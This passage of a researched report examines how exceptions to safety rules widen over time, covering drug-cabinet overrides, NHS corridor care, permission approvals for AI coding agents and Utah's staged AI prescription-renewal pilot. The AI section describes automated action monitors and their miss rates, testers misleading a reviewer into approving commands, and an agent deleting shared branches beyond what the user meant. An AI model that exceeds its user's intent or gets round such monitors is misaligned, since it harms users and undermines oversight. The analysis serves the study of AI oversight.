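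Another measure, which followed a death in Tennessee, makes each override safer but isn't meant to make overrides rarer. The nurse RaDonda Vaught was looking for the sedative Versed and typed "VE" into a cabinet that listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, she then used the override, which opened a larger selection of drugs. She typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She used the exception because her search had failed, not because of an emergency or a staff shortage.

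ISMP recommended requiring nurses to type at least five letters of a drug's name. *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (Kelman, 2022) identified at least seven other mix-ups since 2019 in which staff had typed three letters or fewer. ISMP's former president told Kelman that five letters would prevent almost all such errors, since few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five letters.

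A children's hospital system in the Dallas area tested the rule before adopting it. In American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*, its staff report that nurses took 11 seconds on average in simulated withdrawals, and that 65% needed no help with spelling. They give no figures for errors or overrides before and after the change, so "successful" in the title means that the rule was workable. The hospital exempted its operating rooms and anaesthesia carts because work there moves so fast.

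The delay can be much longer than 11 seconds. A nurse near Atlanta told Kelman she had spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory drug because she had left out the hyphen in its name. Her patient did not need it urgently, but in an emergency the same rule could have done serious harm. ISMP has since called for a broader approach that includes making clinicians select the medical reason when they take out a high-risk drug. Selecting a reason would at least make them think about the trigger each time.

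Pharmacists can also widen the exception deliberately. In one US hospital in the review, a pharmacist-led revision of the rules raised the number of drugs nurses could take by override from 80 to 106 and cut the number of cabinet settings staff had to maintain from 5,600 to 541. The longer list is not in itself a sign of drift, because the people responsible for drug safety decided what belonged on it.

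### Patients in corridors

The default rule in England's National Health Service (NHS) is that hospitals care for patients in spaces designed, equipped and staffed for them. The trigger for an exception is a shortage of these spaces, and hospitals then put patients in corridors, storerooms and waiting areas. Official names for these places include "temporary escalation spaces".

*Patient care in temporary care environments*, published by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) in January 2026, gives the fullest account of corridor care. HSSIB's investigators visited seven hospitals and drew on evidence from ten more. They quote guidance from NHS England, the health service's national leadership, that calls corridor care unacceptable and says it should never be considered standard. The same guidance acknowledges that some hospitals now use it more regularly and "no longer in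 extremis", so an exception meant for emergencies has become routine there.

NHS England's principles cover several parts of a well-made permission. Hospitals should assess the risks, follow an agreed procedure for opening the spaces, maintain standards of care and let staff report concerns. They should collect data and have a clear process for closing the spaces, with oversight from the board. As HSSIB summarises them, the principles do not include a maximum number of patients or a deadline for closing the spaces.

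The hospitals that HSSIB contacted all had written policies, and senior managers decided when to open the spaces. Staff described the spaces as a last resort, but every hospital the investigators observed was using them regularly. Meetings to review the number of free beds sometimes led hospitals to close the spaces, but some reopened them when the beds filled up.

Hospitals also exceeded their limits on scope. They had lists of patients who should not go into a corridor, such as those who needed oxygen or heart monitoring, but staff told HSSIB they sometimes had to put them there anyway. A nurse quoted in *Beyond winter pressures*, a briefing from the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, said her hospital had planned for no more than six corridor patients at a time and now routinely had up to 26. Her account alone can't show how common this is.

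The evidence on the treatment of vulnerable patients is better. UA.News' *Vulnerable patients were placed in corridors at 56% of England's trusts* reports the results of freedom of information requests that the BMJ, a medical journal, sent to hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. In 2026, 41 of 73 trusts had put vulnerable patients, such as children or people with mental health problems, in emergency department corridors, although NHS England had said hospitals should avoid this.

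Some hospitals then fitted out their corridors. HSSIB's investigators saw electric sockets, emergency call bells, oxygen and suction, and one large corridor looked and felt like a ward. These fixtures make the practice easier to continue, since a corridor with oxygen can take patients who would otherwise have needed a proper bed, but they may not have made it permanent.

But managers at several other hospitals had refused to install sockets or call bells because they did not want to "normalise" corridor care. Their hospitals also used the corridors regularly, so the refusal left patients and staff without equipment and did not restore the default rule. One senior sister described a patient collapsing where there was no emergency buzzer, so she had to shout until somebody heard. HSSIB found that care felt calmer and better organised in hospitals that had adapted their spaces. It compares such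 equipment to lifeboats, but the comparison is imperfect because lifeboats are meant for rare emergencies and these hospitals used their corridors regularly.

### What the counts show

The BMJ found through an earlier set of requests that over 532,000 patients received care in escalation areas of English emergency departments in 2024–25, more than in the year before. The Health Service Journal made its own requests and counted 523,858 cases in the year to September 2025. It estimated a national total of about 930,000 by assuming that the trusts that did not reply were similar to those that did.

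NHS England began publishing official figures on corridor care in June 2026. The figures include anyone who spends at least 45 minutes in a clinically inappropriate area, according to Healthcare Management's *Corridor care data to be published from May*. BMJ Group's *Nearly 3000 NHS patients a day are treated in corridors* put the total for May, the first month covered, at around 90,000 patients, or an average of 2,910 a day. The average rose to 3,181 in June, according to Morning Star's *More than 3,000 people a day treated in corridors in June* (2026). By October it had reached 3,558, the highest so far, according to HeadTopics' *NHS Normalizes Corridor Care as Flu Admissions Surge Past Last Year Levels*. In November Jim Mackey, the chief executive of NHS England, said corridor care had become normal in parts of the service.

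The rise from May to October is 22%, but some of it may come from better reporting. NHS England labels the figures experimental on its *Corridor Care* data page and warns that trusts may apply the definition differently. It also plans to lower the threshold from 45 minutes to 30 in 2027–28, which will raise the count even if corridor care itself does not change.

Comparisons with earlier years are even less certain. The October figure for emergency departments alone, 2,718 a day, would come to about 990,000 a year. That is nearly double the BMJ's 532,000 but close to the Health Service Journal's national estimate for the previous year, so most of the apparent doubling could come from counting more hospitals.

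The official count may also be too low. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Corridor care data welcome but accuracy and action are essential* (2026) notes that the count implies corridor care in about one in 21 emergency department attendances, whereas the College's own survey of senior doctors in August 2025 found one in five patients in corridors. The method may explain part of this gap, because a survey taken at a single moment is more likely to include a patient who stays for a day than one who leaves within an hour.

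In December 2026 the nurses' union, the Royal College of Nursing, forecast a million corridor patients by the end of the year and said that the practice was spreading beyond emergency departments (*One million on corridors by end of year*, 2026). The number of corridor patients outside emergency departments rose from 669 a day in May to 840 in October. But their share of the total rose only from 23% to 24%, so corridor care was growing at roughly the same pace throughout the hospital.

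### Shortage or habit

The capacity model fits the corridors better than the drug cabinets. Some nurses used the cabinet exception when the default route was open, and teaching changed what they did. In the corridors, staff disliked the exception and their national leaders condemned it, but it continued because the patients were already there, and a stricter clause would not have given the hospitals more beds.

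Part of the missing capacity is also outside the hospital. *Waiting to get in, waiting to get out*, a blog post from the King's Fund, a health policy institute, points out that while patients wait in corridors, thousands of others lie in beds waiting to go home. Many can't leave because community and social care services have no room for them. A hospital's capacity therefore depends on how quickly patients can leave as well as how many beds it has. Ian Higginson, president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, told Parliament that hospitals had 1,000 fewer beds than the winter before, as reported in LBC's *Terminally ill grandmother, 81, made to sleep on plastic chairs*.

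The fall in beds during a rise in corridor care fits the last column of the table, but nobody has shown that managers closed beds because of corridor care. The cabinet studies also don't show that hospitals cut pharmacists because nurses could override. The two practices support the claim that shortage raises the exception rate, but it remains a plausible guess that a convenient exception then deepens the shortage.

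HSSIB did document a different way of shifting a shortage, from ambulance services to hospitals. Under a national rule, ambulance crews should hand over patients within 45 minutes so that they can answer new emergencies. After the rule came in, ambulances reached people in the community faster, but hospitals reported using corridors more, and some crews left patients in reception areas without telling hospital staff. The deadline gave hospitals extra patients to care for without adding capacity.

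Local management still makes a difference. About 20 trusts accounted for more than half of corridor care in emergency departments in May, according to IBTimes UK's *Shocking NHS Reality*. Those trusts may have had the worst shortages, or they may have managed similar shortages less well. Watford General Hospital, where corridor care had become normal, had eliminated it by July 2026, according to the Morning Star. That claim accompanied a photograph of a minister's visit, so it is weaker evidence than monthly figures would be. If it is right, a hospital can end the practice within about three years.

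An organisation can estimate how much of its exception rate comes from shortage by checking whether the default route was open at the time of each case, much as Paterson and her colleagues did. Suppose the night-scan hospital's system releases 12% of reports by itself, and the rota and workload records show that the radiologists had no time for 5% of all reports. The other 7 percentage points come from habit, convenience or a loose reading of the trigger, and the medical director can reduce them by training staff or tightening the wording. For the 5%, she needs more radiologists, fewer X-rays or another kind of check.

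Some small rural hospitals in the US had too few pharmacists, so nurses took over filling and retrieving drugs, and the hospitals added automatic checks at the bedside. The review of cabinet research reports that quality and safety improved, although the evidence comes from interviews about the hospitals' own experience.

If the director forbids the exception, the cases still have to go somewhere. An ankle X-ray can usually wait until morning, but a patient with no bed may have to stay at home without any care, or in an ambulance, which then can't reach someone having a stroke. Doctors and nurses told HSSIB that corridors were the "best worse" option, and NHS Providers' *Trusts determined to prevent 'corridor care' becoming 'business as usual'* (2026) uses almost the same words on behalf of hospital managers. These people see the alternatives every day, but nobody has measured well whether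 their judgement is right. HSSIB found that hospitals recorded too little about who went into the corridors, for how long and what happened to them.

The ban in principle may have made those records worse. HSSIB found that some trusts reported no corridor care while using similar spaces under other names, and thought hospitals might be reluctant to report a practice that national bodies had told them to avoid. When a rule forbids an exception but the missing capacity isn't supplied, the reported rate can therefore fall while the actual rate keeps rising.

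## How repeated approval loses its value: the case of AI coding agents

Corridors fill up and X-rays go unread because nobody is free to deal with them. A default rule can also fail when a reviewer approves every action but has stopped checking many of them. The recorded exception rate then stays at zero because every action still has a person's approval.

The best data on repeated approval come from AI coding agents, programs that write software and do related tasks on a developer's computer, such as running tests, installing components and deleting files. Anthropic has published counts of how users of its agent, Claude Code, answer permission requests. OpenAI has published some comparable figures for its agent, Codex.

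Two mechanisms can make a reviewer less careful. Approval fatigue comes from answering too many requests. *Automation complacency* is the habit of watching a system less closely because it usually works, especially while busy with something else. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue but could make complacency worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain.

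### How a coding agent asks for permission

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. The request shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The developer can approve once, approve and stop further requests for similar commands, or refuse. Some requests also offer to switch the whole session to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the actions.

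| Setting | Who checks an action | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-off approval | The developer | One action |
| Standing allow rule | Nobody, if the command matches the rule | Until somebody deletes the rule |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, with a few exceptions | One session, or every session if the developer makes it the default |
| Auto mode | A second AI model | One session, or every session if it is the default |

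According to Anthropic's permissions guide, when a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that project. One keystroke in the middle of another task thus turns a single approval into a conditional permission with no end date.

Such a rule matches the wording of a command, so its real scope can be hard to see. A rule that allows `git log` lets the agent read a project's history, but one that allows everything beginning with `git` also covers commands that discard work. A rule for `python` is broader still, because the agent can write any Python program and run it.

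Auto mode still applies the narrower allow rules and lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the second model, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

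### What developers did with the settings

People gave the agent more freedom as they used it more. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the share of sessions with full automatic approval at about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions. By 750 sessions, it was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

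Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw their agents but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So a user who interrupts twice as often may mostly be directing the work.

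The comparison also involves different people. The data covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic adds that part of the rise may come from people changing a default that never suited them.

The August figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also cover the other settings. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear from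 the announcement whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given up most of the protection of Manual mode without formally leaving it.

The 97% approval rate alone does not prove that people had stopped checking. If only 3% of the commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex does not get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

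Anthropic's better evidence is the contrast between single commands and plans, which Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans, so the same people were evidently willing to refuse the agent when they had a proposal to think about. But people reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command, so the two rates measure different kinds of decision.

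Anthropic reported an earlier approval rate of 93% in its account of how it built auto mode. A rise to 97% means refusals more than halved. People may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

### The same pattern at OpenAI

Codex runs most actions inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer, and asks for approval only before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users avoided these requests by switching to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

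OpenAI also released an automated reviewer in response, in April 2026. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven of the 720. Codex then found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Users therefore had three requests to answer instead of 720.

In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. OpenAI published no figure for how many a person would have caught. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

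Since users of two products with different designs wrote the same overbroad rule, the cause probably lies in how agents ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, supports this. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. Requests show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

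### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organisations and customers using Claude through cloud providers could still choose, but current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode for them too. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the individual and team plans the following week.

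Developers who had already chosen a default mode kept it, although many were asked once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, and individual developers can leave it with one key press.

The change also took some freedom away from the agent. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit anything, such as the one for `python`, so the second model now checks commands that used to run unseen. But developers who had made bypass mode their default stay in it unless they accept the offer to switch, so the change does least for those who had the weakest protection.

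The purpose of auto mode had also grown. In describing how it built the mode, Anthropic said it was meant for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. The company called it "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully. By August, users started in auto mode whether or not they were careful about approvals.

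### A dangerous command in the middle of the work

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

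The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only the testers or only auto mode caught the danger. The rest of this table is calculated from these counts.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
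| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The number in the top row is small, so using both safeguards would have added little protection. If the testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not explain how it chose the moment for each dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline would come from differences between testers.

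Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers were already missing about 83% near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

The last possibility is the most serious limit on the study. A developer who approves the deletion of a real customer database may lose their job, while a tester who does so in a practice environment loses nothing and finishes sooner. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for people working on something they care about, and nobody knows by how much. Anthropic also designed the study, chose the commands and sells the product that performed best. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, because among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25%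 more code changes.

The choice of clearly dangerous commands may also have favoured auto mode. In real work, the danger often depends on what the user meant, which the user knows but the second model has to infer. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent started deleting the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

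In an earlier test on 52 real actions of this kind, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

That test also shows that the people who build the check face pressure to reduce interruptions. The check has two stages, a quick first look and a slower second look at whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic's engineers, like its users, accepted more risk in return for fewer interruptions, though the engineers measured the added risk. They could loosen the check further in the same way, and users would notice only that it interrupted them less.

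Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, perhaps because of the kind of work they were doing, and this could distort the comparison. The flagging could also distort it. If a session was flagged because auto mode had blocked something, it would count as a session without harm and lower auto mode's percentage.

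### What developers say about their own checking

Two independent surveys suggest that inattention is common outside the laboratory, though less widespread than in Anthropic's test. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

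In interviews, developers connected this with a lack of time. One said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read nothing and shipped the result once it passed a test. Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Some relaxed for better reasons, because they worked in a closed-off environment or had seen the agent do the same task well several times.

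Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed systems would learn from a user's past answers which actions to allow. If the user approved an action carelessly because they were tired or running late, the system would allow that action from then on.

About three-quarters of respondents still said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrative control of a machine. These answers are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The researchers also recruited part of the sample through their own contacts.

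In the November survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Many developers who checked the agent's code were therefore not closely checking what it did to their computers while writing it. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most could not have gone back to check later.

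Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of activity explained about 2%. If developers widened permissions because evidence supported it, their choices should depend more on the work, with more freedom for low-risk tasks. Developers who gave more autonomy did not compensate with other safeguards. For most types of action, people working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve without close review.

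This looks more like drift than a series of considered decisions. But the survey can't show that people become careless because they give so many approvals. Wu and colleagues list that as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Letting people write the rules in advance

If people decide badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

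One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated check allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
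| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated check, then person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, 20 percentage points less after adjustment than those who decided every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already working, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the time. They felt as much in control as everyone else.

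The problem is clearest with requests to read private information. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", although none of the day's tasks required such access. They couldn't have known in advance that they wouldn't need it, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

The experiment does not explain why people with their own rules approved so much more. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because the group that faced the most requests refused the most. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Eighteen requests are also too few to show what happens after several hundred, and no one's real money or messages were at stake.

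Yan's participants had no real stake either, but those who decided on every action still refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Read recent bank transactions", while Anthropic's testers saw a computer command. The two studies differ in many other ways, but people seem to check better when they can see what they are agreeing to, which also fits the high rejection rate for plans and the complaints about uninformative requests.

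In the second group, the automated check referred every unrequested action to the user, so its effectiveness depended on the user's answer. Users approved almost half of these actions.

### Was the change drift or a better safeguard?

On one reading, an exception became the default because people had stopped checking. Users wrote rules that covered nearly everything, a quarter of sessions began with the checks off, and the company then moved the official rule towards what people were already doing. The company was partly responsible for the poor state of human review, since it had designed requests that were frequent, hard to understand and easy to turn off permanently. It could have tried to improve the requests before changing the rule, for example by showing which files a command would change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes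 were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action.

On the other reading, Anthropic replaced a weak safeguard with a stronger one. Requiring a person to approve each action protects nobody if the person approves nearly everything, and it can do harm by making the work look supervised. Willison (2026) accepts this argument in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although he had predicted a disaster like Challenger's for coding agents in 2026. He agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

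Both readings are partly right, because they describe different decisions. Before August, the widening was mostly drift, as users expanded permissions one keystroke at a time, usually without evidence and often because they were in a hurry. Anthropic's decision in August comes closer to authorised expansion, because the company made it openly, published its evidence and made it easy to reverse. For the average user, the evidence that auto mode beats clicking through requests is fairly strong, even if the real gap is much smaller than 89% against 13.6%. People would have to become several times more attentive on their own projects to match auto mode.

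The evidence is much weaker for careful reviewers working on important systems, where Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. It is also weaker for the October extension to other apps, because the published figures cover only Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. The other apps serve people who use the agent for email, documents and shopping. Yan's experiment is the closest evidence on such people, and in it the arrangement with an automated check did no better than asking about everything.

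### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would randomly assign consenting developers' real sessions to manual approval or auto mode and count cases of serious unintended harm in both groups. The people grading the harm should not know which mode was used. If such harm occurs in one in 1,000 manual sessions and auto mode halves that rate, the study would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's February report drew on 500,000 sessions for a single chart, so a vendor could run a study of this size.

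Researchers could check whether fatigue is the cause by planting harmless test requests at random points in sessions on people's own projects. If people catch far fewer at the fiftieth request than at the first, the number of requests is the cause. If they catch few at any point, but many more when the request explains in plain words what will happen, vendors could have fixed human review instead of replacing it.

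It would also help to know whether the check and the agent make the same mistakes. At Anthropic both are usually Claude models, so they may misjudge the same actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the check's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A result of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher number means they tend to fail on the same actions. Anthropic's published miss rates, 17% on real actions by its agent and 11% on planted commands, would give about 1.5. This is only suggestive, because the 17% comes from 52 cases and an earlier version of the check.

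A study should follow the same developers for a year or more after they switch to auto mode. Auto mode returns decisions to them only after repeated blocks or when something unusual comes up, which may be rare. If they catch fewer dangerous actions at those moments than they did in their first month, the new default will have replaced approval fatigue with automation complacency.

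## How staged permissions move from human review to independent action

Anthropic changed its users' default in one step, but an authority can instead loosen review in stages. Usually, a person first approves every action before it takes effect. If the system does well enough, people check every action after it takes effect, and later only a sample. The system must pass a test before moving to the next stage, so each loosening should rest on results from the previous stage.

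Whether staged permissions widen by authorisation or by drift depends on who decides that the system has passed each test, what evidence they need, and whether they can send it back a stage. The US state of Utah has published unusually full records of one staged permission, which lets an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renew patients' prescriptions. The same questions apply to software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and to the permits for Waymo's driverless cars in California, which lost access to freeways in November 2026.

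### The rules Utah set aside

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In Doctronic's case that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. All three parties signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its published version is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

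Normally, a licensed practitioner must authorise each renewal. The agreement lets Doctronic's system authorise renewals for 12 months, and the Division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The Division also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The waiver does not cover anything else Doctronic sells.

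Utah could waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The permission therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to act, which the agency could reverse without Utah's agreement.

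To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records held by the company Surescripts, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

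The agreement's drug list has 192 entries in nine classes, from vitamins and blood pressure tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. It has no controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may abuse them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This seems inconsistent with the list's inclusion of the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

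### Three phases and the tests between them

| Phase | What a physician checks | How long the phase lasts under the signed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The first 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, after it has gone | The next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month, after they have gone | Until the agreement ends |

The largest change comes between phases one and two, because in phase two a physician may not find a mistake until after the patient has taken the tablets. The agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two review.

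In phase three the physicians could easily miss an uncommon mistake. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in ten of them. A 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those mistakes, and a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance. The agreement also calls for a quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed to physicians, but the worst mistakes would probably be among those it did not pass on.

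Before the first change, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure the share of requests that the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no passing threshold for any of these measures. The approval rate does not measure safety, since it can rise either because the system has improved or because it is approving requests it should reject.

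Doctronic also sends the office a monthly report, which must include the numbers of renewals the system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, any harm the company learns of, and a random selection of successes and failures. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the first two monthly reports on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and leave most measures of health and cost for later phases. The office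 could therefore loosen review before it knew whether patients benefited, even though that benefit is the main reason for taking the risk.

The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and it can impose further safeguards. But the agreement does not automatically return the system to an earlier phase. After a serious mistake in phase three, somebody in the office would have to decide to return it to phase one.

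### The first 250 cases

Accounts of the pilot differ on what must happen before phase one ends. The signed agreement sets the threshold at the first 250 patients in total, but *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in January 2026, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve the move. The FAQ gives no date for the change, so the January report may have described a plan or an early amendment.

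The new rule is much stricter. Only five of the 192 entries are blood thinners or related drugs. If these made up 2% of requests, the first 250 would include about five of them, and under the old rule the system could have started renewing blood thinners based on results for allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs. If the groups are the same as the nine classes on the drug list, Doctronic's physicians would now have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group could advance.

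Counting each group separately also makes the permissions easier to withdraw, because the office could return one group to full review and leave the others alone. But 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting a rare harm. Even if physicians found no serious mistakes in it, the true rate could be about 1%.

### Five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

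A second physician then reviewed those disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| System recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
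| First physician wanted more information, second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| System passed the case on, physician agreed | 193 |
| System passed the case on, physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

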